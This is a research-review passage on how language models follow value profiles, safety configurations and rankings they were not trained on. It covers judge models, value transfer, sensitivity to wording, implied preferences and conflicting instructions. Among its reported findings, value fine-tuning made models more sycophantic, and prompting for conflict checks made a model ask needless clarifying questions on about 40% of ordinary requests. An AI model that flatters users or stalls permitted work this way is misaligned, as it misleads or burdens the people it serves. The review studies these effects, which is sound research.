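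These gains are better evidence than a simple comparison of edited and unedited answers, because the researchers added the objectives one by one. Editing tends to improve an answer in every respect. In a separate experiment, asking only for better instruction following also raised the scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. A further rise when the researchers add a new description is harder to explain unless the model is using that description.

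When the list included all ten objectives, the 7-billion-parameter editor raised the win rates of Llama 2 70B's answers on the six new objectives by an average of 14.25 points. In the paper's main experiment, which listed only the four trained objectives, the same editor raised that model's win rates by about 27 points. These figures suggest that a little over half of the effect carried over to the new objectives. The comparison is loose because a list of ten objectives is harder to satisfy than a list of four, and the six new objectives may be harder in themselves.

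However, at least some of the six values are new examples of categories already covered in training. Factuality requires correct answers with nothing invented, and training had already included "should not tell lies" and a requirement to tell the full truth. Specificity, which calls for facts and details, is close to helpfulness. Fairness, which requires the model to consider different points of view, is less like anything in training. Adding it improved fairness in the two larger editors but made the answers less readable and less factual than before.

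Conciseness may be the most informative of the new objectives, because a model that has learned to make answers more helpful and complete will often make them longer. A model that relied on trained habits should therefore do badly when asked for shorter answers. The two smaller editors did badly, and the 13-billion-parameter one did better. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger model's greater ability to interpret instructions in its prompt. That fits the view that a model learns what a new value means in pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches it the habit of acting on it, though results from three sizes of one design can't establish this.

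### Judges that must apply new rules

Much of the work on new categories in 2025 and 2026 concerns judges, models that decide whether an answer breaks a given set of rules. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, but the comparisons are cleaner because each item has a label that depends on the rules supplied.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to keep a judge from memorizing its training categories by inventing new ones. For each training conversation, a language model proposed two categories missing from the rules, one that would make the final answer a violation and one that would not. The researchers randomly added these to the rules and removed existing categories, then recalculated the label. An answer that was safe under the original rules could become unsafe because a new category covered it.

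They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the invented categories. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed violations and false alarms. BeaverTails uses familiar rules, while CoSApien and DynaBench use rules absent from training. People wrote the configurations in CoSApien.

| | BeaverTails | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.762 | 0.814 | 0.734 |
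| Trained without invented categories | 0.910 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
| Trained with invented categories | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.758 |

Training without the invented categories greatly improved the judge on familiar rules but not on new ones, and it made the judge worse on DynaBench. Adding the invented categories raised the scores on both tests of new rules. It did not change the score on BeaverTails, which tests familiar rules, so that benchmark alone would not have shown the improvement.

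The size of the benefit is less certain because the tests are small: CoSApien has only 200 answers and DynaBench has 543. Both tests differ from the training rules in wording and length as well as in category, so the gain can't be attributed to new categories alone. The method also produced about 260,000 examples with invented or missing categories, and some of the invented categories may well resemble the rules in the tests.

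Jiang and colleagues also tested how the judge treats a category that is removed from the rules, which is directly relevant to values a profile doesn't mention. With the full rules, the judge flagged about 84% of answers that broke one rule. When the researchers deleted that rule, it still flagged about 72%. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, it flagged only about 14%. Other rules may have covered some of the same answers, but the researchers also acknowledge a remaining bias towards common safety norms. The judge apparently kept applying its usual standards when the rule was missing, and mostly stopped only when the text explicitly permitted the answers.

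*SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a model that judges text and images. The judge's training examples include the same content under different rules, as well as rules from outside the original taxonomy. *SingGuard* argues that this training is needed because a model won't necessarily adapt its judgment when a new policy is placed in its prompt.

Other results suggest that training on written rules often helps mainly with rules of the same kind. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding safety policies to a small judge's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark whose policies came from the same domain, but the gains on two other benchmarks were minor. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports strong results on unseen rules for a judge trained on a mixture of data. However, a judge trained only on the paper's own rule data did not match the best judges on standard safety tests, which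 were outside that data's domain.

A better design would keep researchers from choosing an easy category. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a judge on one of five image-safety policies, whose categories differ in number and detail, and evaluates it on the others. Because different organizations drew up some of these taxonomies, the differences between training and test look more like those a model would encounter in use. The same design would suit value profiles, with one theory of human values for training and another for testing.

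### Which values move together

It would be useful to know in advance which trained values will affect a value that was absent from training. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on examples of one value also brought out related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values they tried, including ones as different as curiosity and honesty, made the models more validating and sycophantic and their language more human-like.

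*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* measures these side effects on a much larger scale. Its 66 values come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, and being considerate towards third parties. The researchers could assemble 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of the 49 and measured how its behaviour changed on all 66, which produced a table of 49 rows and 66 columns. They made eight such tables, using four base models and both DPO and SFT.

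To measure adherence to a value, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who is in a hurry demands a single firm answer about when to prune roses, although the right answer depends on local conditions. A language model scores how far the reply favours each value, and the average over all relevant scenarios gives an adherence *a* between 0 and 1. If training on value $v_1$ changes adherence to value $v_2$ from *a* to *a′*, the transfer score is

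$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

The score is the change in adherence divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because it could have risen by at most 0.4. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A plain difference would treat a rise from 0.9 to 1 the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, although adherence could not have risen any further in the first case.

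Training Qwen3 8B on a value with DPO gave an average score of 0.33 for that value. The effect on other values averaged 0.18 in absolute size, more than half as large as the intended effect. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

### Why descriptions are a poor guide to transfer

Similarity in meaning between values would have been almost useless for predicting these effects before training. The researchers measured this similarity by running the values' descriptions through an embedding model. Across all pairs of values, its rank correlation with the transfer score was only 0.05, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the pairs in exactly the same order and 0 that they were unrelated.

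Similarity between the model's internal representations of values was a better predictor of transfer, with a correlation of 0.45. To measure it, the researchers collected replies that supported each value and replies that opposed it, then averaged the model's activations over each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the value, and the researchers compared these directions across values.

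Similarity is the same in both directions but transfer is not, so the highest possible figure was about 0.89 rather than 1. For instance, training on honesty might make a model more willing to admit mistakes, while training on admitting mistakes might have less effect on honesty in general. Even so, a figure of 0.45 leaves most of the pattern unexplained.

The problem seems to be the descriptions rather than the embedding model. When the researchers gave the same model examples of behaviour for and against each value, its predictions improved substantially. Values with quite different descriptions can still involve overlapping changes in behaviour. For example, training for brevity might also remove warnings, even though requests for brevity and for warnings have little meaning in common.

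This makes it harder to certify that a test value is new. Comparing descriptions can catch paraphrases, but it may miss a value that training has already shifted through another that seems unrelated. Comparing activations should give a better estimate of how far the test value is from the trained ones. That estimate might also transfer between models, since the pattern of similarities was much the same across all combinations of base model and training method, with an average correlation of 0.84.

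Activations can also suggest how to group values into categories. The researchers used them to sort 266 values seen in conversations with Claude into four groups: emotional support and healthy relationships, rigorous work, care for society and third parties, and professional and intellectual integrity. They then applied these groups to the values in the transfer tables. On a clustering score where random groups average zero, the four groups scored 2.61, compared with 1.62 and 0.95 for two earlier taxonomies. Holding out one of these groups would probably be a harder test than holding out a category that someone drew up by reading descriptions.

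Each of these models was trained on a single value, and none received a value profile to follow, which seriously limits what the tables can show about profiles. Training on a single value changes what a model does by default, whereas profile training should teach it to follow whichever values the profile describes. A model that has learned to do this might follow two values with similar descriptions equally well, regardless of how similar their activations are. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that descriptions are useless as instructions. It does suggest that if a model hasn't learned to follow profiles, the values that dominated its training may affect its answers in ways that their descriptions don't predict.

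### Sets of values that fit together

The same study trained models on several values at once. The researchers drew 64 sets of six values and trained a copy of Qwen3 8B on each set, with 2,000 preference pairs per value. They defined a set's coherence as the average similarity of its 15 pairs of values, measured with the activation directions. They sampled equal numbers of sets from four levels of coherence to make sure the sets differed.

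The researchers then tested how well each model's values held up under pressure. They gave the model a scenario that called for one of its trained values, inserted a reply that violated that value as though the model had written it, and added a bland user request to hear more. A robust model returned to its values, while a fragile one continued in the direction of the inserted reply. The measure counts only cases where the model had followed its values without this interference, so a model couldn't score badly merely because it had learned little.

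Models with more coherent value sets tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers calculated coherence from the descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant, so a set with a coherent description may not produce a robust model.

One possible explanation is that when six values call for nearly the same behaviour, all 12,000 training pairs reinforce it. When the values call for different behaviours, each gets fewer examples, and training on the others may partly undo it. If so, coherence makes training more effective without making the model any better at handling a value absent from training. In profile training, coherence could even weaken that ability, since closely related values give a model little practice at changing its behaviour when the description changes.

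## Unfamiliar wording

A researcher can test whether a model handles unfamiliar wording by rewording a training profile without changing its requirements, giving the model both versions with the same requests, and comparing the answers. The reworded items have the same correct answers as the originals, so they need no extra knowledge. They may still be harder to read, so the adjusted gap remains the fairer measure.

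### One clause in seven forms

The table rewrites one clause from the shampoo buyer's profile, "Put animal welfare before cost."

| Change | New version | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How animals are treated matters more to me than price. | The whole answer |
| Negation | Never let a low price outweigh animal welfare. | The whole answer |
| Indirect statement | It's cheap, but they test it on rabbits. My grandmother would hate this. | The recommendation, if the user shares her view |
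| Register | animals b4 price pls | The recommendation, though the tone may relax |
| Length | A paragraph about the user's pets that ends with the same demand | The recommendation |
| Format | Priorities: (1) animal welfare, (2) cost | The whole answer |
| Language | Le bien-être animal passe avant le prix. | The recommendation, though perhaps in French |

Some rewrites only look equivalent to the original clause. "Don't put cost before animal welfare" would let the model weigh the two equally, which the original rules out, so a different answer could be correct. In the grandmother sentence, the opinion is someone else's, and the model has to infer that the user agrees. If the rest of the profile doesn't make this clear, asking the user would be better than guessing. The model can also learn about the reader from register and language, so a fair test scores the recommendation and ignores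 harmless changes in style.

### How much wording matters without profile training

Models that follow prompts but have had no profile training can be surprisingly sensitive to wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave such models 100 short tasks, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They worded this requirement in several ways and counted the words in the answers. The table shows averages for the 11 models in their main analysis.

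| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

The last figure comes from a second run, in which the plain command scored 49.2%. Negation alone can't explain the pattern, since "Do not fail to" contains two negatives and did not lower success. In nine of the models, a longer affirmative sentence also lowered success by 6.7 points, and one that put the number at the end lowered it by 18.2 points. When the task was to produce JSON, a data format, the "avoid" wording scored 7.6 points higher than the plain command.

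The models scored 12.2 points lower on "Your answer should have no length other than N words" than on the plain command. Five annotators all agreed that this wording requires exactly N words, so ambiguity doesn't explain the drop either. Wording also changed how the models ranked, with nearly a quarter of the pairs of models swapping places under "Use no word count except N".

Exact word counts are a strict test, because one extra word makes an answer wrong. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" wording lowered success only from 89.4% to 80.6%. Most value clauses are more like this range than an exact count, since many different answers can put animal welfare before cost.

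Rewording appears to matter less for questions about values. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a language model to reword questions about what to protect, such as a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models across 262 matched pairs. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed nine models' average accuracy on a test of social bias by less than 2%, but testing each kind of paraphrase separately revealed sensitivity that the averages had hidden. Both studies reworded the questions, so neither shows what happens when the profile itself changes.

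Persona descriptions are closer to value profiles. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests models that play participants in psychology experiments. Three versions of the prompt presented the same demographic facts as a bullet list, running text or an indented block, with reworded instructions around them. The score for reproducing human results varied by 1.3 to 13.3 points across the three versions, depending on the model and the experiment. Changing the persona's design made a larger difference in every case, but a 13-point difference is still enough to create or hide a typical generalization gap.

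Models are also sensitive to the wording of the system message that carries a profile. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested three rewordings of a system message for labelling work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Depending on the rewording, between 84.3% and 88.7% of 1,000 labels stayed the same. That message contained labelling rules rather than a value profile.

Results on register and length are less specific. In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025) rewrote questions about social situations in the styles of people of different ages and genders, which significantly affected models' performance. Longer descriptions seem to help little. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), more elaborate personas did not fundamentally change how faithfully models reproduced people's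 behaviour.

Negation also causes errors when it changes the right answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) argues that a model can understand a prohibition and still fail to obey it. A profile that forbids products tested on animals might therefore work less well than one that asks for cruelty-free products.

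### Preferences the user only implies

Ordinary models also score lower when preferences are stated indirectly, though not mainly because they can't interpret the statements. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users and expressed each preference in four ways: a direct statement, an explicit mention in a conversation about something else, a hint such as a rhetorical question, and feedback spread over several conversations. In one experiment, Qwen3 235B answered requests after a very long conversation history, with the five most relevant exchanges repeated at the end. For awareness of the preference, it scored 4.45 out of 5 with direct statements, 3.89 with hints and 3.70 with scattered feedback.

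In a much easier test, the relevant conversation came immediately before a multiple-choice question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite identified the implied preference 96% to 97% of the time, compared with 56% when it saw no conversation. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding a hint in a long history and then using it. Replacing the repeated exchanges with a memory system that stores summaries raised Qwen's scores for the two implied forms to 4.22 and 4.29. Indirect wording would probably do less harm in a short profile at the top of the prompt.

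*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of how the search fails. One user said outright that they were lactose intolerant. Another said "the salad fits my dietary needs, the others don't", when every other option contained dairy. The second remark shares no words with the later request, so methods that search for matching text missed it and chose a dairy dessert.

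Training can improve how well models use stated preferences, but it is unclear whether the improvement extends to implied ones. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 1,000 preferences in one direct and two implied forms. Prompted models generally found the implied forms harder, though which of the two was harder varied by model. After fine-tuning on 80% of the topics, Mistral 7B followed preferences much better on the remaining 20%. The paper doesn't report whether a model trained on one form follows preferences expressed in another.

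### What a single template can teach

Profile training can add to this sensitivity if its profiles all come from a few templates. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on safety configurations whose 2,560 possible texts all come from ten templates. One published example introduces a supportive assistant and authorizes it to relax its limits for a named type of harm.

Only the permitted categories and their definitions change within a template. A model could do well by finding that part of the message and checking the request against it, without learning to recognize permissions worded differently. The test on held-out categories couldn't expose this weakness because its configurations also came from templates.

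Liu and Tang (2026) measured template dependence directly in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, using a model trained on musical constraints rather than values. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 4B to write tunes that met demands a program can check, such as key, metre and length. A fixed template turned each set of demands into a prompt. Liu and Tang then reworded 400 test items without changing the demands.

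The share of tunes that met every demand fell by 0.122 in the trained model and by 0.050 in the untrained one, so the adjusted gap is 0.072. In the original wording, the trained model scored about 0.90 on these items and the untrained one about 0.16. Roughly 90% of the gain from training therefore carried over to the new wording, and only a small part depended on the template. As a fraction of its original score, the trained model lost less than the untrained one, about a seventh compared with almost a third.

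Training on three wordings instead of one removed the loss, but it also lowered the score by 0.057 on a test with varying numbers of constraints. Adding a Chinese version of the prompts to the training data did not improve compliance with requests in Chinese. That result comes from only one small model and one language, but it suggests that a few translated profiles may not be enough to make a model work equally well in both languages.

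Leaving a whole grammatical construction out of training can hurt performance far more. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) describes robot-control models fine-tuned only on affirmative instructions. In one set of trials, the robots succeeded on 91.6% of affirmative instructions but only 12.4% of negated ones, such as "Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks." A training method aimed at negation raised success on negated instructions to 88.8% without demonstrations of negated tasks, and success on affirmative instructions barely changed. Adding an exclusion changes the task as well as the wording, so these results don't reflect wording alone. Still, a model trained only on profiles that state what users want could have similar trouble with profiles that state what they don't want.

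Researchers have proposed more general remedies. *Position* (2026) argues for making consistent answers under paraphrase an explicit goal of training. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *CURP*, trained a system that converts a user's history into combinations of entries from a fixed codebook before the language model sees it. When they paraphrased the histories of 100 users, this system was the most consistent, while methods that put the text directly in the prompt were only moderately consistent. But a codebook could blur distinctions that matter, for example by putting concern for laboratory animals and concern for farm animals in the same entry.

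### When people write the configurations

Zhang and colleagues also tested their trained model on CoSApien, a benchmark whose configurations didn't come from templates. Two professional red-teamers, who specialize in finding ways to make models misbehave, drafted ten scenarios, which the researchers reduced to five. Each has a detailed configuration and 40 requests. Two other specialists reviewed the material.

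These configurations make finer distinctions than the templates. A game studio allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. A publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions forbids alcoholic drinks. Given this rule and a request for a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about a character who serves juice, coffee and tea.

A human annotator scored the answers. The comparison model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning only. In the table, "self-filtered" means this model checked its own answers and replaced those it judged forbidden with refusals. In the "human-filtered" version, answers were replaced based on the annotator's verdicts, which no deployed system could rely on.

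| | CoSA-Score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, five examples in the prompt | 0.363 | 64.5% | 23.5% |
| Comparison model, self-filtered | 0.402 | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| Comparison model, human-filtered | 0.580 | 64.5% | 0.0% |
| Model trained on configurations | 0.597 | 77.0% | 8.0% |

About 91% of the trained model's helpful answers stayed within the rules, compared with 77% for the self-filtered model. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of templates, that the model would fail without the familiar sentences.

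The score of 0.597 can't be compared with the 0.408 that the same model scored on trained categories in the template-made test, because the CoSApien requests are easier. The template-made test drew its requests from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers. The CoSApien requests are less risky, and only 21 of the 200 mix allowed and forbidden content, which is the hardest kind to handle. A model can therefore score higher on them even if the new wording makes it follow the configuration less well.

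Part of the trained model's 0.195 lead over the comparison model may come from its starting point. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different version of Llama from the comparison model, and the results include no score for that version before training. A single annotator scored all the answers, so the results don't show how much the ratings depend on one person's judgment.

CoSApien differs from the template-made configurations in content, length and requests as well as wording. This combination can affect performance, since the judge that Jiang and colleagues trained improved on CoSApien only after its training rules included invented categories. Specialists could isolate the effect of wording by rewriting the template-made configurations in their own words while keeping the same permissions and requests.

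### Unusual personas

A profile can have a familiar format and still describe someone unlike the users in training. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and had Llama 3.1 405B infer what sort of user would like each answer. Every inferred persona follows the pattern "The user is... and prefers...". They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using only the personas inferred for the preferred answers.

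The personas behind rejected answers provided a harder test. Human raters found them plausible but thought they would apply to fewer people. Both the persona-trained model and a baseline trained by DPO on the same data without personas received the persona at test time. The score averages the persona-trained model's advantage over the baseline in personalization and in general quality, where 0 is an even match and 100 means winning every comparison that wasn't a tie. The advantage was 13.4 for common personas and 23.7 for these uncommon ones.

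A model trained without personas already favors popular tastes, so it is a weaker baseline when the user's taste is uncommon. The larger number therefore doesn't mean that the model served unusual users better than typical ones. The pattern also depends heavily on one of the three datasets, a collection of dialogues. On a dataset of memory aids for vocabulary, the advantage was smaller for uncommon personas (13.3) than for common ones (20.7).

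Eight students then wrote 144 personas and rated the answers. For requests for advice, they rated the persona-trained model's answers as significantly better tailored and about equally good at answering the question. The improvement was minor for requests from the dialogue dataset. So training on personas in one fixed pattern helped with descriptions that real users wrote, at least for some requests.

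The same model wrote inaccurate, biased or irrelevant text to fit some adversarial, irrelevant and sensitive personas. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the model treating every persona as harmless. They give examples but no failure rates, so how often this happens is unknown. A model that had learned a general rule of following the persona could make the same errors, so they aren't evidence that this model relied on memorized phrases.

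Irrelevant details also affect ordinary prompted models. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that adding a name or a favourite colour to the prompt significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. Tests with irrelevant personas therefore need a baseline measured before persona training. Balepur and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant and undesirable personas to the training data, with examples that teach the model when not to adapt its answer.

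## Clauses that conflict

When clauses conflict, a low score may mean either that the model ignored the profile or that the profile had no definite instruction to follow.

### Four kinds of conflict

Some clauses agree on most requests but conflict on a few. Suppose a user wants local produce and a small carbon footprint. Local apples in October satisfy both clauses. In January, however, local tomatoes probably come from a heated greenhouse, and imported ones may have caused lower emissions. A model that follows the profile notices the conflict, applies any ranking the user gave, and still does what it can for the lower-ranked clause. Without a ranking, several answers are defensible. Such conflicts are fairly common when people seek advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model classify 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. It found 92 requests for personal advice,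 23 of which involved opposed values.

Some clauses conflict whatever the request. For example, no answer can follow both "Write exactly five sentences" and "Write at least ten sentences". The model can ask which one the user meant, or choose one and say so. Choosing silently is worse, because the user may never notice that the model ignored the other.

A clause can also conflict with the user's request, and the right response then depends on who wrote the clause. If a user wrote "No spoilers" in her own profile and asks how a film ends, she probably intends an exception, and the model should tell her. If a shop's system message includes "Don't discuss other shops' prices" and a customer asks about them, the usual convention gives the shop precedence, so the model should say that it can't help with that. If the model can't tell who wrote the clause, either response could be right.

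Conflicts between a clause and a model's trained default are harder to spot, because the profile contains only the clause. For example, a novelist may want harsh criticism from a model that learned to be encouraging, and following the profile means giving it. But developers intend some defaults, such as refusing to help with violence, to hold under any profile. Cases in between are disputed, such as how far a model should support a user who ranks wealth above family obligations.

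### Why a test needs a stated ranking

If a user asks for animal welfare and low cost without ranking them, a researcher can record which one the model favours but can't mark either choice wrong. The test then measures the model's own priorities, which is what some researchers want to know. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to expose these priorities using pairs of values that conflict in Schwartz's theory. But the priorities may not carry over between settings. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that rankings inferred from models' answers predicted the models' behaviour in another test only some of the time.

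Another option is to treat indecision as a valid answer. *CLASH*, a dataset of 345 high-stakes dilemmas with 3,795 individual perspectives on them, lets researchers study ambivalence as well as firm choices.

When a profile ranks its values, the test has a right answer, but a model can reach that answer through its own preferences instead of by following the ranking. Reversing the ranking helps detect this. Suppose a model recommends a cruelty-free shampoo over a cheaper one 90% of the time when the user puts animals first, and 70% when the user puts cost first. Reversing the ranking changed the rate by only 20 percentage points, so the 90% alone overstates how closely the model follows the ranking.

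Researchers also need requests on which the ranked values disagree. A pipeline called ConflictScope, which Liu and several co-authors published in 2026, generates them automatically. As *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* explains, each scenario has a description *d*, a set *A* of two possible actions, and two values. Each value acts as a function that picks one of the actions, and the scenario counts as a conflict only if the two values pick differently:

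$$v_1(d, A) \neq v_2(d, A)$$

The same study used ConflictScope to measure transfer between its 66 values. The researchers dropped 116 pairs of values whose descriptions were too similar to yield a real conflict, generated 20 scenarios for each remaining pair, and kept those that passed a quality check, which left only five or six per pair. Each value appears in more than 300 scenarios on average, so the test can estimate how strongly a model favours one value overall, but only roughly how it ranks the two values in any particular pair.

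The study's transfer score is a variant of ConflictScope's steerability score. Both express a model's improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. This works well when the system message gives a ranking of the user's priorities, because a model gets no credit for priorities it already shared.

### Profiles with opposed values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested real people's rankings of Schwartz's values, some of which are opposed by design. They surveyed 959 people in the United States and selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. They scored each value relative to the person's own average, so a negative score means the value matters less to that person than their other values do on average.

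Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two opposed values favour different choices. In one, the person can take a six-month residency to document street vendors, but has a sister with newborn twins and three older neighbours who rely on them for medication deliveries.

Most of the 19 values have little to do with any one request, so the system selects two. A language model rates each value's relevance, $r_v$, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the person's score for the value, $u_v$, and keeps the two values with the highest products:

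$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

Suppose the person scores 1.6 for wealth, 1.5 for achievement, 1.2 for independence and 0.1 for caring, and the relevance ratings for these values are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying each score by its rating gives 0, 0.75, 1.2 and 0.1. The system selects independence and achievement and leaves out wealth, even though wealth is the person's highest-scoring value. It also selects at most two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities.

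The researchers compared three ways of using this selection. Targeted prompting names the selected values and the lower priorities in the prompt. Activation steering adds a direction for each selected value to the model's activations. LoRA-DPO trains a separate adapter for each value, using DPO to favor answers that express it. They tested the last two with and without the targeted prompt.

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. Alignment is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's scores. GPT-4o rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5, where 3 is adequate.

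| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: alignment | Llama 3.1 8B: logic | Qwen3 8B: alignment | Qwen3 8B: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 4.01 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
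| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

LoRA-DPO with the targeted prompt gave the best alignment on both models. On Qwen3 8B the prompt alone came close, perhaps because that model follows explicit instructions better. GPT-4o wrote the full-length answers used to train the adapters, and a smaller model from the same family rated the results, so the LoRA-DPO scores may be somewhat inflated. The comparison between the targeted prompt and the full profile doesn't have this problem, and the targeted prompt also scored higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by 0.354 to 0.214.

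The targeted prompt's advantage seems to depend on stating which values have lower priority. When the researchers removed those values and kept only the two most relevant ones, alignment on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile.

A model's defaults can also distort a comparison between users. With no personalization, Llama's alignment was 0.24 for people who most value protecting nature and −0.04 for people who most value power over others. With the best method, these rose to 0.61 and 0.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that values such as power and wealth are the hardest to steer towards. The final scores support this, but alignment rose more for the people who value power (0.45 against 0.37). The default did limit the effect of the full profile, which raised alignment by only 0.08 for people who value power, compared with 0.18 for people who value nature.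 The stronger methods largely overcame this limit.

GPT-4o rated the personalized answers as less logical. With the best method, Llama's rating fell by about 0.6 points, and the ratings for two of the Qwen conditions fell below adequate. Human ratings for the same method on Llama fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o partly penalized advice for its values rather than its reasoning. The size of the decline is uncertain because the human raters barely agreed with one another and did not rate the activation-steered answers, which had the lowest scores.

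The targeted prompt also had only a small effect on human ratings. People rated how strongly answers emphasized the selected values on a six-point scale, and answers averaged 4.62 with the prompt and 4.44 without personalization. None of these measures shows whether the person whose profile was used would have preferred the advice.

### Contradictions within one message

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 short tasks with incompatible instructions, such as naming a data field "deliveryDate" or "delivery_date". A program checked which instruction each answer followed. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the answers that followed either, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. The researchers tried both orders, so the wording of a particular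 instruction doesn't explain the result. The pattern also held when both instructions were in the system message, where the models followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time.

Splitting the lines between two messages weakened the effect. Models followed the first line only 23% to 63% of the time, so a correction that would fail at the end of a profile may work if the user sends it in a later message.

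*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order effect. It used longer requests, such as one for a formal email that had to meet half a dozen kinds of requirement, and added a demand that contradicted one of the requirements. Models were more likely to obey the later of the two. The results may differ because the studies used different models, but the position of the task may matter too. In *ConInstruct*, the contradictory demands were part of a longer description of the task, where a later demand can look like a correction. Laddha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the success of lines placed after the task.

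Strict wording can also affect which clause a model follows. *IHEval* reports that when instructions from different sources conflicted, models obeyed the higher-ranked source more often if its instruction was stricter, and less often if the other instruction was. Specific clauses are often strict, so a model might follow "Use two sentences at most" over "Explain things fully" because the first is stricter, though *IHEval* compared strictness, not specificity.

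An answer can compromise between two opposed values in a way that it can't between two incompatible names for a data field. For example, it can recommend a mid-priced shampoo from a brand that does some animal testing, though that may satisfy nobody. Kim and colleagues' models tended to favour one value over the other instead of compromising.

Models seldom asked for clarification in either study. Laddha and colleagues searched for keywords and found that at most 2.9% of the answers that chose a side mentioned the conflict or hedged. When a request contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best in He and colleagues' test, pointing out the problem 45% of the time and asking for clarification 36% of the time. When asked directly whether a request contained a contradiction, it achieved an F1 score of 87.3%, so it could usually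 recognize one. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Telling a model to ask about conflicts can also make it ask when there are none. When prompted to check for conflicts and request clarification, GPT-4o asked for clarification on about 96% of contradictory requests, but also on about 40% of requests with no contradiction. A user with a long profile could find needless questions this often more annoying than an occasional wrong guess.

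### Obeying a written ranking

Ranking the clauses should make most of these questions unnecessary, and capable models usually follow a ranking when they have only one thing to decide. Laddha and colleagues numbered each line and told the models that lower numbers took priority. Among answers that chose a side, Qwen3.5 122B followed the rule 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. The smallest models followed it about 51% of the time.

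Models have more difficulty when instructions have many levels of priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 853 tasks in which instructions inside one message have up to 12 levels. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. This score understates how well the model handles each conflict, because a single mistake fails the whole task. Half of the tasks had about 13 demands each on average, and a model that met each demand 94% of the time, independently, would pass only about 45% of them.

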